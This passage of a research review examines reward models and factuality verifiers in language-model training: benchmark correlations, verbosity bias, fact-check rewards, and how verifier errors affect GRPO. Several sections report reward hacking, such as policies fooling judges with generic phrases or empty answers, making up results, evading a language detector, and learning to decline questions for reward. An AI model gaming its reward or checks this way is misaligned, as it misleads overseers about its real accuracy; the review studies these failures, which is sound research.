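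The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at picking answers, but PPO with the top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The usual explanation is that these reward models didn't match the policy. The mismatch was within one model family, although it is sometimes described as a difference between families. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B are both fine-tuned from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Malik and colleagues tested no reward model from another family in PPO, because a reward model is awkward to use when it divides text into different tokens from the policy. We therefore don't know how one based on Qwen, for example, would have done.

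The experiment also doesn't explain why the mismatch hurts. The researchers found separately that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so a Llama-based one might misjudge Tulu's answers. But the best-of-16 answers also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the Llama-based reward models were better than the rest at choosing among them. The problem therefore probably starts after PPO has changed what the policy writes, or depends on the size of the score differences rather than their order. The strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model may also matter, although reducing it did not close the gap.

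The PPO results are limited as evidence about factuality in two ways. The researchers report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any decline later in training. They also give no correlation between the factuality score alone and PPO results, so their finding that factuality is the best predictor applies only to best-of-N. They recommend copying the *recipe* of a high-scoring reward model and training a new one from the policy's own lineage.

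### Other benchmarks and other outcomes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had earlier reached a different conclusion about which scores matter, using the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark. One part of PPE contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 questions with checkable answers, on general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Each question comes with 32 responses from the same model, some right and some wrong, which is closer to what a reward model receives in training than responses from many models would be.

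They then had each of nine reward models choose preferred and rejected answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's responses to 8,000 prompts. They trained Llama on each set of pairs with DPO and put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes. The new models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

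Among the subjects with checkable answers, mathematics predicted these ratings best. The correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.75 for mathematics and 0.49 for general knowledge, the subject closest to factuality. With only nine reward models, that gap could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings better than accuracy on checkable answers did, and Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it may be at the lower end because they compared many measures before choosing the best.

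Given pairs of right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions, Nemotron-4-340B chose the right one 70% of the time, the second-highest score among the nine reward models. Yet the policy trained on its choices got the lowest rating from voters. They may have disliked the policy's style, or the low rating may have been due to chance, but nobody measured whether its answers were more accurate. The nine reward models might have ranked differently if the researchers had used factual accuracy as the outcome.

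Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected over 18,000 pairs of answers for *RMB*, covering 49 kinds of request, and used GPT-4 rather than people to decide which answer was better. Three annotators who compared a sample of pairs agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of those about helpfulness and 78.0% of those about harmlessness. The researchers then tested how well reward models' benchmark scores predicted best-of-5 results on three outside tests. Scores for picking the best of several answers predicted these results better than scores for judging pairs, which is perhaps to be expected, since best-of-5 is the same task. They didn't train any policies, because reinforcement learning was too slow and unstable.

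| Benchmark | Who or what judged the answers | Use of the reward model | Outcome | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Two language models (factuality part) | Best-of-16 | Seven tests, mostly not factual | Factuality |
| RewardBench 2 | As above | PPO | Nine tests | None once scores pass about 50 |
| PPE | Voters and answer keys | DPO | Votes by Arena users | Accuracy on human votes; among checkable subjects, mathematics |
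| RMB | GPT-4 | Best-of-5 | Three tests | Picking one winner over several rivals |

These results don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. In best-of-N, only the top-ranked answer counts. In DPO, the reward model scores the starting model's answers once, whereas in PPO it may have to score text unlike anything in the benchmark. Votes complicate the comparison further, because a voter who doesn't check the facts can prefer a false answer.

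A claim that a benchmark "correlates with downstream performance" means little unless the outcome is specified. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that higher scores were associated with larger gains from best-of-N sampling, but only in programming and mathematics and with a single policy. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) claims a strong correlation between its benchmark and alignment performance. It also found that reward models often fail to capture several dimensions of preference at once, which is consistent with the uneven scores in RewardBench 2. None of these correlations is with the factual accuracy of a trained policy.

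Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the Arena ratings better than its average score did, with a correlation of 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. If they are right, a high average gives little reassurance when the factuality score is low. The result may carry over to factuality, but the categories tested were types of prompt, such as hard or easy, and did not include factuality.

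### Preferences for long and elaborate answers

Ranking tests also show that the answers people prefer are not always the accurate ones. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary by Frick, Li and colleagues of their benchmark, includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer. It matched 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts, beating five trained reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B at 59.3%. On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the baseline averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing, and on programming it got only 31%. Length therefore helps to predict which answer people will choose but is almost no help in predicting which one is right. Training a reward model to predict such votes can therefore reinforce a preference for longer answers.

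The hard questions in *RM-Bench* test whether reward models favour style over correctness by giving the wrong answer the longer or more elaborate style. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six reward models on the benchmark's chat questions, which include pairs that differ in factual correctness. INF-ORM, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B, chose the right answer on 77.5% of the normal questions but only 25.1% of the hard ones. Guessing would have got half of the hard questions right, so the style of the wrong answers was swaying the model. All six models scored below 36% on the hard questions.

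A reward model can be trained to resist this. OffsetBias, which was trained on data designed to remove such biases, matched only 59.1% of the votes on hard prompts. But it chose the right answer in 64% of the pairs with a checkable answer, the second-highest score among the nine reward models in the DPO experiment. Despite its low agreement with individual votes, it produced a policy that people liked, which came fourth in the Arena ratings.

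There is less evidence about confident or agreeable answers. The benchmarks here vary length and formatting, but none separates a confident tone or agreement with the user from correctness. The experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier comes closest. Training on human preferences made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators, but the experiment doesn't show whether confidence, clearer wording or something else convinced them.

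### Adding fact checks to the reward

If a preference score doesn't track facts reliably, a developer can add a second score that does. Peng and colleagues combined the two in a system called RewardAgent:

reward = λ · preference score + the sum of w · check score over the checks that apply

The system uses a value of 1 for λ and every weight w. A language model first decides which checks apply to the prompt. One check concerns factuality. For another, the system writes and runs a short program to test whether the response follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

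The factuality check takes less work than FActScore's because it examines only the points on which two answers differ. A language model lists the differences, writes queries about them, gathers evidence from a search engine or its own memory, and gives each answer a 0 or a 1. How much this changes the ranking depends on the scale of the preference scores. The check can decide which answer wins when their preference scores differ by 0.3, but not when they differ by 2.

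The table shows how often each version chose the better answer, in per cent. ArmoRM is the preference reward model on which RewardAgent is built, and JudgeBench is a separate benchmark, used here for its knowledge questions:

| Judge | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| With checks by GPT-4o mini, from memory | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
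| With checks by GPT-4o mini, with search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| With checks by Llama 3 8B, from memory | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| With checks by Llama 3 8B, with search | 76.0 | 49.9 | 55.2 |

The largest gain is on the hard questions, where style had misled ArmoRM. The fact-checking procedure mattered as much as the extra model. When Peng and colleagues replaced the step-by-step check with a single request to GPT-4o mini for a score, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%, slightly below ArmoRM alone. They also tested search with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on JudgeBench and RM-Bench. It made results worse in every case except Llama 3 8B on JudgeBench, and they suspect that irrelevant search results caused this.

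The system was also poor at deciding when to check facts. With Llama 3 8B, forcing it to use the factuality check on every JudgeBench question raised accuracy from 52.9% to 73.1%.

Peng and colleagues also trained a policy. They had Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then used either ArmoRM or RewardAgent (with Llama 3 8B working from memory) to choose the best and worst answers for DPO. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model scored 54.8% before this training, 51.6% after training on ArmoRM's choices and 55.3% after training on RewardAgent's. Training on ArmoRM's choices alone made the model worse at recalling facts, and RewardAgent's checks prevented this. The half-point gain over the original model could be noise.

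On TruthfulQA, by contrast, training on ArmoRM's choices raised the score from 39.5% to 44.4%, and training on RewardAgent's raised it to 48.5%. So a preference reward model can improve a policy on one factual test and harm it on another. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the fact check, because RewardAgent's choices also reflected its check on instructions.

The reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, described earlier, has similar components, but they started with accuracy and added a preference judgement to cover everything else. Peng and colleagues started with preferences and added fact checks because preferences didn't adequately reflect accuracy.

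## How do a verifier's errors change what the policy learns?

During reinforcement learning, every wrong verdict becomes a wrong reward. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose each answer contains one claim, such as a birthplace, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is true, then

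expected reward = FPR + J · r

where FPR is the share of false answers it accepts and J is Youden's J. For Verifier 1 from the earlier examples, which accepts 85% of true claims and 20% of false ones, this gives 0.85 for a true answer and 0.20 for a false one.

GRPO then subtracts the average reward of the group. If a share x of the policy's answers is true, that average is FPR + J · x, so

expected reward − group mean = J · (r − x)

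The false-positive rate cancels out, leaving a result proportional to J. When 80% of answers are true, a perfect verifier gives true answers +0.20 and false ones −0.80. Verifier 1, with a J of 0.65, gives +0.13 and −0.52. Verifier 2 accepts 97% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so its J is 0.37 and it gives +0.07 and −0.30. All three push the policy in the same direction, but more weakly as J falls.

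Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a true answer then exceeds that of a false one by

advantage gap = J / σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Verifier 1 accepts 72% of answers, so σ is 0.449 and the gap is about 1.45. Verifier 2 accepts 89.6%, so σ is 0.305 and the gap is about 1.21. A perfect verifier would produce a gap of 2.5. Dividing by σ brings the two verifiers closer together because Verifier 2's rewards vary less.

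The formula assumes very large groups. With eight answers per question, the gaps shrink to about 1.29 and 0.86. Verifier 2's gap shrinks more because it accepts all eight answers in 42% of groups, compared with 7% for Verifier 1. The policy learns nothing from such groups.

### The sign of J

Rad and colleagues use the gap to predict how the policy changes over time. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

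dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. At a J of zero, the policy only drifts at random. A negative J means that the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and wrong answers take over.

The squared terms make learning slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If p is exactly 1, nothing changes. A policy that never gives Ada Verhoeven's correct birth year can't learn it from any verifier, because there is no correct answer to reward. It could only learn to leave the year out.

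According to this analysis, a noisy verifier with a positive J slows the policy's learning but doesn't change its final accuracy. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 would require roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. The final accuracy is unaffected only if training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point towards more wrong answers, which more training can't correct.

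They tested the predictions on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Hidden tests decided whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped some verdicts at random. They trained the model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with eight programs per problem and no penalty, and ran each setting five times. The table shows how many of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt:

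| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

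The two settings with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. Their formula suggests the danger depends on how often the policy is right. At the model's initial success rate of about 13%, with groups of eight, the advantage gap is 0.75 when all errors are false negatives and 0.60 when all are false positives. If 80% of answers were true, as in the example with Verifiers 1 and 2, the gap would be 0.61 with only false negatives and 0.73 with only false positives. Random false positives may therefore do less harm than random false negatives when most of a policy's claims are true.

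In a small test for *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after GRPO training with a clean verifier, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. If the policy was right about half the time during training, the formula implies that the two kinds of error should have lowered the average by almost the same amount. It doesn't explain the extra point lost to false positives, but that difference may be chance, since each figure averages only three runs.

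Some models improve even when their rewards contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including one in which Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, although it should have learned nothing from rewards with a J of zero. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. Improvement in such a model is weak evidence that it learned anything from a noisy verifier.

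### From one claim to a whole answer

Long answers contain many claims, so the reward has to combine the verdicts. For example, an answer might contain 20 claims, checked by a verifier that rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones. The verifier's J on single claims is 0.75, better than either verifier above.

Suppose first that an answer gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts every claim and 0 otherwise. A perfect answer then gets 1 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and an answer with one false claim gets 1 with probability 0.95¹⁹ × 0.2, or about 8%. The verifier's J on whole answers is therefore only about 0.28.

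Alternatively, the reward can be factual precision. The perfect answer averages 0.95 and the other 0.9125, a difference of 0.0375. But each score varies by about 0.05 (one standard deviation) because of the verifier's mistakes, so the noise is larger than the difference. If the policy writes one answer of each kind, these are the possible outcomes:

| Reward | Perfect answer scores higher | Tie | Answer with one false claim scores higher |
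|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the verifier accepts every claim | 33% | 62% | 5% |
| Share of claims accepted | 58% | 24% | 18% |

Factual precision separates the two answers more often, but it also puts them in the wrong order more often. Neither reward is clearly better for this pair. In large groups, the advantage gap would be about 0.7 with either reward if half of the policy's answers were perfect and half contained one false claim.

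The choice of reward matters much more for a policy that makes several mistakes per answer. If four of the 20 claims are false, the verifier accepts every claim in only about 7 of 10,000 answers, so in nearly every group all the answers score zero. Removing one false claim would add almost nothing to this all-or-nothing reward, but it would raise factual precision by 0.0375 on average.

This calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different claims are independent. They often aren't, because one failed search can affect every claim about the same person. If mistakes cluster within an answer, the verifier accepts every claim in more of the perfect answers, but the share of claims it accepts varies more between answers. A correlation of 0.1 between mistakes on any two claims would raise the standard deviation of that share for a perfect answer from 0.05 to 0.08. The calculation also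 doesn't apply to a judge that reads the whole answer at once, like the one used for the binary reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

Mistakes can also be shared between *answers*, which turns out to matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short programming problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, plus a small penalty for badly formatted answers, so it resembled factual precision with three claims. They inverted 10% of the test results in four ways. The scores are the average share of tests that programs passed on 90 other problems, with the format penalty included:

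| What the researchers inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result for every answer in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's result for every answer in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every result for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

In all four cases, J on a single test is 0.8 and the expected reward for a given program is the same, but errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected answers separately. Inverting a whole group changes the sign of every advantage, and this happens 10% of the time, so on average 80% of the correct signal remains. Separate errors change the order of answers within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't undo that. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

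Models can tolerate a lot of shared error. When rewards for whole groups were inverted 20% of the time, Qwen3 8B scored on average within one point of its result with clean rewards, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three points. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions and still raised a Qwen model's score from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they inverted 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

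A missing encyclopaedia entry may resemble the shared kind of error. If it makes the verifier reject every answer's claim about where Verhoeven was born, all the answers lose the same amount and the comparison between them hardly changes. Errors that depend on how each answer words the claim should do more damage. But if the verifier always rejects a true claim that only some answers include, training will repeatedly reward answers that leave it out. Verhoeven's medal, which was real but absent from the search results, is such a claim. Plesner and colleagues could not test the effect of repeated errors like this because they redrew the errors each time a problem came up.

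### Accurate rewards that barely differ

As mentioned at the start, Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly. The cause is low *reward variance* (the variance of the scores that it gives to the policy's own answers to a question). Their bound says that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

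so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

To test this, they trained a policy based on Pythia, a family of small open models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of people. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from elsewhere. They also made a version of the true reward that kept the order of the answers but moved their scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

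| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on pairs of the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Model trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward never misranked a pair, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training questions, optimizing against one of the less accurate models raised the true reward faster than optimizing the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

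After one pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule, because there were only seven rewards and the researchers had deliberately made one of them perfectly accurate with a low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

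High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues paired several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking could have identified the best one for each.

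If a verifier returns only 0 or 1 and accepts a fraction q of answers, its reward variance is q(1 − q), which is largest when it accepts half of them. In the one-claim example, the variance is 0.20 for Verifier 1 and 0.09 for Verifier 2. For the policy with four false claims in every 20, the all-or-nothing reward has a variance of 0.0007. Variance can also come from random mistakes, which make rewards differ between answers without adding information.

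GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would largely cancel the compression of the true reward but also magnifies any noise in the scores.

### Errors that the policy can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. A *random* error depends only on whether the answer is correct, while a *systematic* error depends on some property of the question or answer, such as its format, its language or a particular word. Gupta and Joshi adopt this distinction and add a third term, *exploitable*, for a systematic false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

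Most evidence about verifier errors comes from mathematics and code, where researchers can compute the correct reward and compare it with the one they used. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a policy, of which 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Factual answers contain many claims and often have no answer key, and these differences could matter.

Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. The models got about 20% of answers right before training, and about 90% after training with a verifier without the added errors.

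| Error built into the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower, usually with a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Accepts numbers close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer with a certain harmless phrase | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer with a word linked to a bad habit | Falls to nearly zero |

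The last two rows describe nearly the same flaw, but the results were very different. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for the harmless phrase and 0.6% for the other word, compared with 85.6% for clean training. With the harmless phrase, the model mostly kept its correct working and added the phrase at the start. With the other word, the model wrote its solutions differently, making up results instead of calculating them.

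To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues calculate the advantage that a perfect verifier would give each answer, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. They call this average the *conditional advantage*. If it is negative, training collapses when the trigger is common at the start, but a rare trigger usually disappears before it does harm. If it is positive, the trigger spreads and progress stops early because the verifier soon accepts almost everything.

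A policy can collapse even when its verifier has a good J. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are in a certain style, and only 10% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the others. The verifier accepts every answer in that style and judges all the others perfectly. It therefore accepts all the correct answers and about 17% of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.83. But answers in that style always get a reward of 1, while the others get 0.5 on average. Adopting a style is usually much easier for a policy than becoming more accurate. If the style spreads to every answer, accuracy will fall from 46% to 10%.

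In this example, J never becomes negative, because the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The same was true of the arithmetic experiment that ended near zero. Rad and colleagues' prediction fails here because it assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

The arithmetic experiments also included a case where fewer initial errors led to a worse result. The verifier that accepted numbers close to the correct one originally allowed near misses in either direction. The researchers then restricted it to near misses above the correct number, or only those below. Both versions gave fewer false positives at the start, but the models trained with them ended up worse, probably because the verifier now rewarded a consistent bias. A fact-checker that overlooks exaggeration but catches understatement might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

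Systematic false negatives were less harmful because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. One model switched to another language and the other learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. Avoiding rejection may do more harm with factual claims. If a verifier rejects heavy paraphrases, as the ones Godbole and Jia tested often did, the policy could copy the source's wording, which would do little harm, or drop the claims, which would make its answers less informative.

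### Errors in real verifiers

The researchers chose the triggers in these experiments, but policies also find flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a case from Zhao and colleagues in which generic opening phrases could fool the language model used as the judge. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of one such phrase. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

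Other flaws do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a standard set of programming tests that accepts some wrong programs. Each flaw always rewards a specific wrong program for a specific task. Gupta and Joshi found that the flaws inflated the training reward by about 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points. The wrong programs that were rewarded didn't become more common during 800 steps of training. This is probably because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task earns nothing on the next, so the policy had no general trick to learn.

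The policy can learn one false claim from the encyclopaedia entry that wrongly gives Leiden as Verhoeven's birthplace, and it can't use that error to get other false claims accepted. But the leniency towards copied wording that Godbole and Jia found applies to any subject, so a policy could use it far more often.

A verifier's errors can also do harm without giving the policy a trick to exploit. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers the model itself had given. Gupta and Joshi report that performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A factuality verifier that works from memory could have a similar effect if it has learned the same falsehoods as the policy, because it would confirm the false claims the policy is inclined to make.

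### How a verifier's accuracy drifts

Random errors occur at the same rates throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors change as the policy does. When Egashira and colleagues trained a policy with the verifier that accepted near misses, the verifier's false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. The verifier stayed the same, but the policy learned to write wrong answers that it accepted. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, which left the policy little to learn from.

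Drift can occur even when the policy is becoming more accurate. Suppose Verifier 1 checks 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. Of these, 160 are obvious falsehoods, and it accepts 10% of them. The other 40 are plausible, and it accepts 60%. It therefore accepts 16 + 24 = 40 false claims, which is its usual 20%. Training removes three-quarters of the obvious falsehoods, because the verifier nearly always catches them, and leaves the plausible ones:

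| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehoods | 160 | 40 |
| Plausible falsehoods | 40 | 40 |
| False claims accepted | 40 of 200 | 28 of 80 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 35% |
| Youden's J | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The policy now makes far fewer false claims, but the verifier is worse at judging those that remain. If all the obvious falsehoods disappeared, J would drop to 0.25. An error rate measured before training would then make the verifier look much better than it is.

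Some direct evidence suggests that stronger models' answers are harder for verifiers to judge. In work by Yefan Zhou and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Its J on the stronger models' answers was therefore at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct answer. These figures compare different models without reinforcement learning, so they don't show how quickly a verifier becomes less accurate as one policy trains. Gupta and Joshi regard drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have reference answers.

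The same verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If factuality verifiers behave the same way, a policy will often go unrewarded when it gets an obscure fact right.

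## Has training against factuality verifiers made models more factual?

Automatic measures suggest that training against factuality verifiers has made models more factual, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. But people have checked few of these results, and an independent group that retrained models with five published methods in 2026 found almost no improvement.

### Four reported successes

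Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the reward with terms for precision, detail and relevance, and Chen, Asai and colleagues used the all-or-nothing check for contradictions. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for stating facts they had already learned. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate each step of their reasoning and leave the unreliable parts out of the answer.

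| Study | Starting model | Judge during training | Reported result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | VeriScore run on Llama 3.3 70B, plus a relevance judge | Factual precision 45.0% → 68.1% | Original VeriScore |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B, looking for contradictions with web pages | Incorrect claims in long answers 61.9% → 37.5% | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
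| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | Checklist of verified facts and a small truthfulness model | FActScore 46.8% → 61.2% | Automatic checks with retrieval |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | VeriScore labels, without reinforcement learning | VeriScore F1 61.5 → 71.8 | VeriScore run on GPT-5 |

Software did the grading in all four studies. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human validation, which they attribute to its cost, citing FActScore's figure of $4 per answer.

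Some graders were more independent of the training judges than others. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with their own fast version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original, which runs on different models. Both versions follow the same procedure and rely on Google Search, so the evaluation could miss any exploit that works on both. Chen, Asai and colleagues used graders that differed more from their training judge. The judge read whole answers, while the graders were models from another company that checked one claim at a time. They also tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, so that result didn't depend on a language model's opinion. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, and GPT-5 wrote the answers they trained on as well as powering the grader.

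### Precision without relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama to imitate the most precise of ten answers it had generated for each question. This alone raised average precision on six benchmarks from 45.0% to 55.9%, but cut the number of supported claims per answer by a quarter. Reinforcement learning then raised precision further and restored the lost detail.

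They repeated the reinforcement learning with parts of the reward switched off. In the table, λ is the weight on detail, and the last column gives the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
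| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The researchers had warned that rewarding precision alone would teach the model to write less. In this experiment, however, the model wrote more supported claims than before, perhaps because the precision term has 1 added to its denominator, which favors longer answers. If 80% of claims are supported, an answer with 5 claims scores 4/6, or 0.67, and an answer with 50 claims scores 40/51, or 0.78.

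The model's answers became less relevant instead. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Anyone judging by the factual scores alone would have chosen the version in the third row, which had the best precision and few unsupported claims, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest.

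The main model is the one in the fourth row, so the detail term did not contribute to the headline result. The relevance term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, yet it raised the preference rate from 43.5% to 54.4%.

The main model's gain over DPO could come from reinforcement learning, the change of reward or both. The DPO model reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but GPT-4o preferred only 37.8% of its answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had chosen the DPO pairs by precision, without considering relevance.

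### Why a yes-or-no reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues suspected that partial credit encourages such behaviour, because a model can get it by changing its style. They trained Qwen3 8B once with VeriScore as the reward and once with their binary check. In long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 40.6% with VeriScore and to 37.5% with the binary check. The runs differed more in general quality, measured with AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests. The score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore but only to 53.9 with the binary check.

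The researchers don't mention a relevance term in the VeriScore reward they used for comparison. The loss of quality may therefore be the same one that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they left relevance out, not a weakness of every continuous reward.

Three further experiments give better reasons for the binary design. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, with a cutoff of 0.5, still lowered the quality of answers. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led the policy to write true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the policy learned which styles scored higher. The best results came from giving each whole answer one of two scores.

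A reward for avoiding contradictions also rewards a model for not answering. Under the verifier's instructions, an omission is not an error, so "I don't know" always gets a reward of 1. An attempted answer gets 1 only if it contains no detectable error, so the reward alone would favour refusing every question the model isn't sure to get right. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

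With a suitable penalty, Qwen3 8B was fairly good at choosing what to leave out. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. It also learned to decline short questions. The shares below follow from the published error rates and accuracies:

| | PopQA (short trivia) before / after | GPQA before / after |
|---|---|---|
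| Right | 20% / 18% | 49% / 44% |
| Wrong | 71% / 27% | 50% / 28% |
| Declined | 8% / 55% | 1% / 28% |

The trained model answered slightly fewer questions correctly and far fewer incorrectly. When the researchers told it to guess, it did as well as before on both sets. Training had therefore barely changed the model's knowledge but had taught it when not to answer, which is still an improvement for many users.

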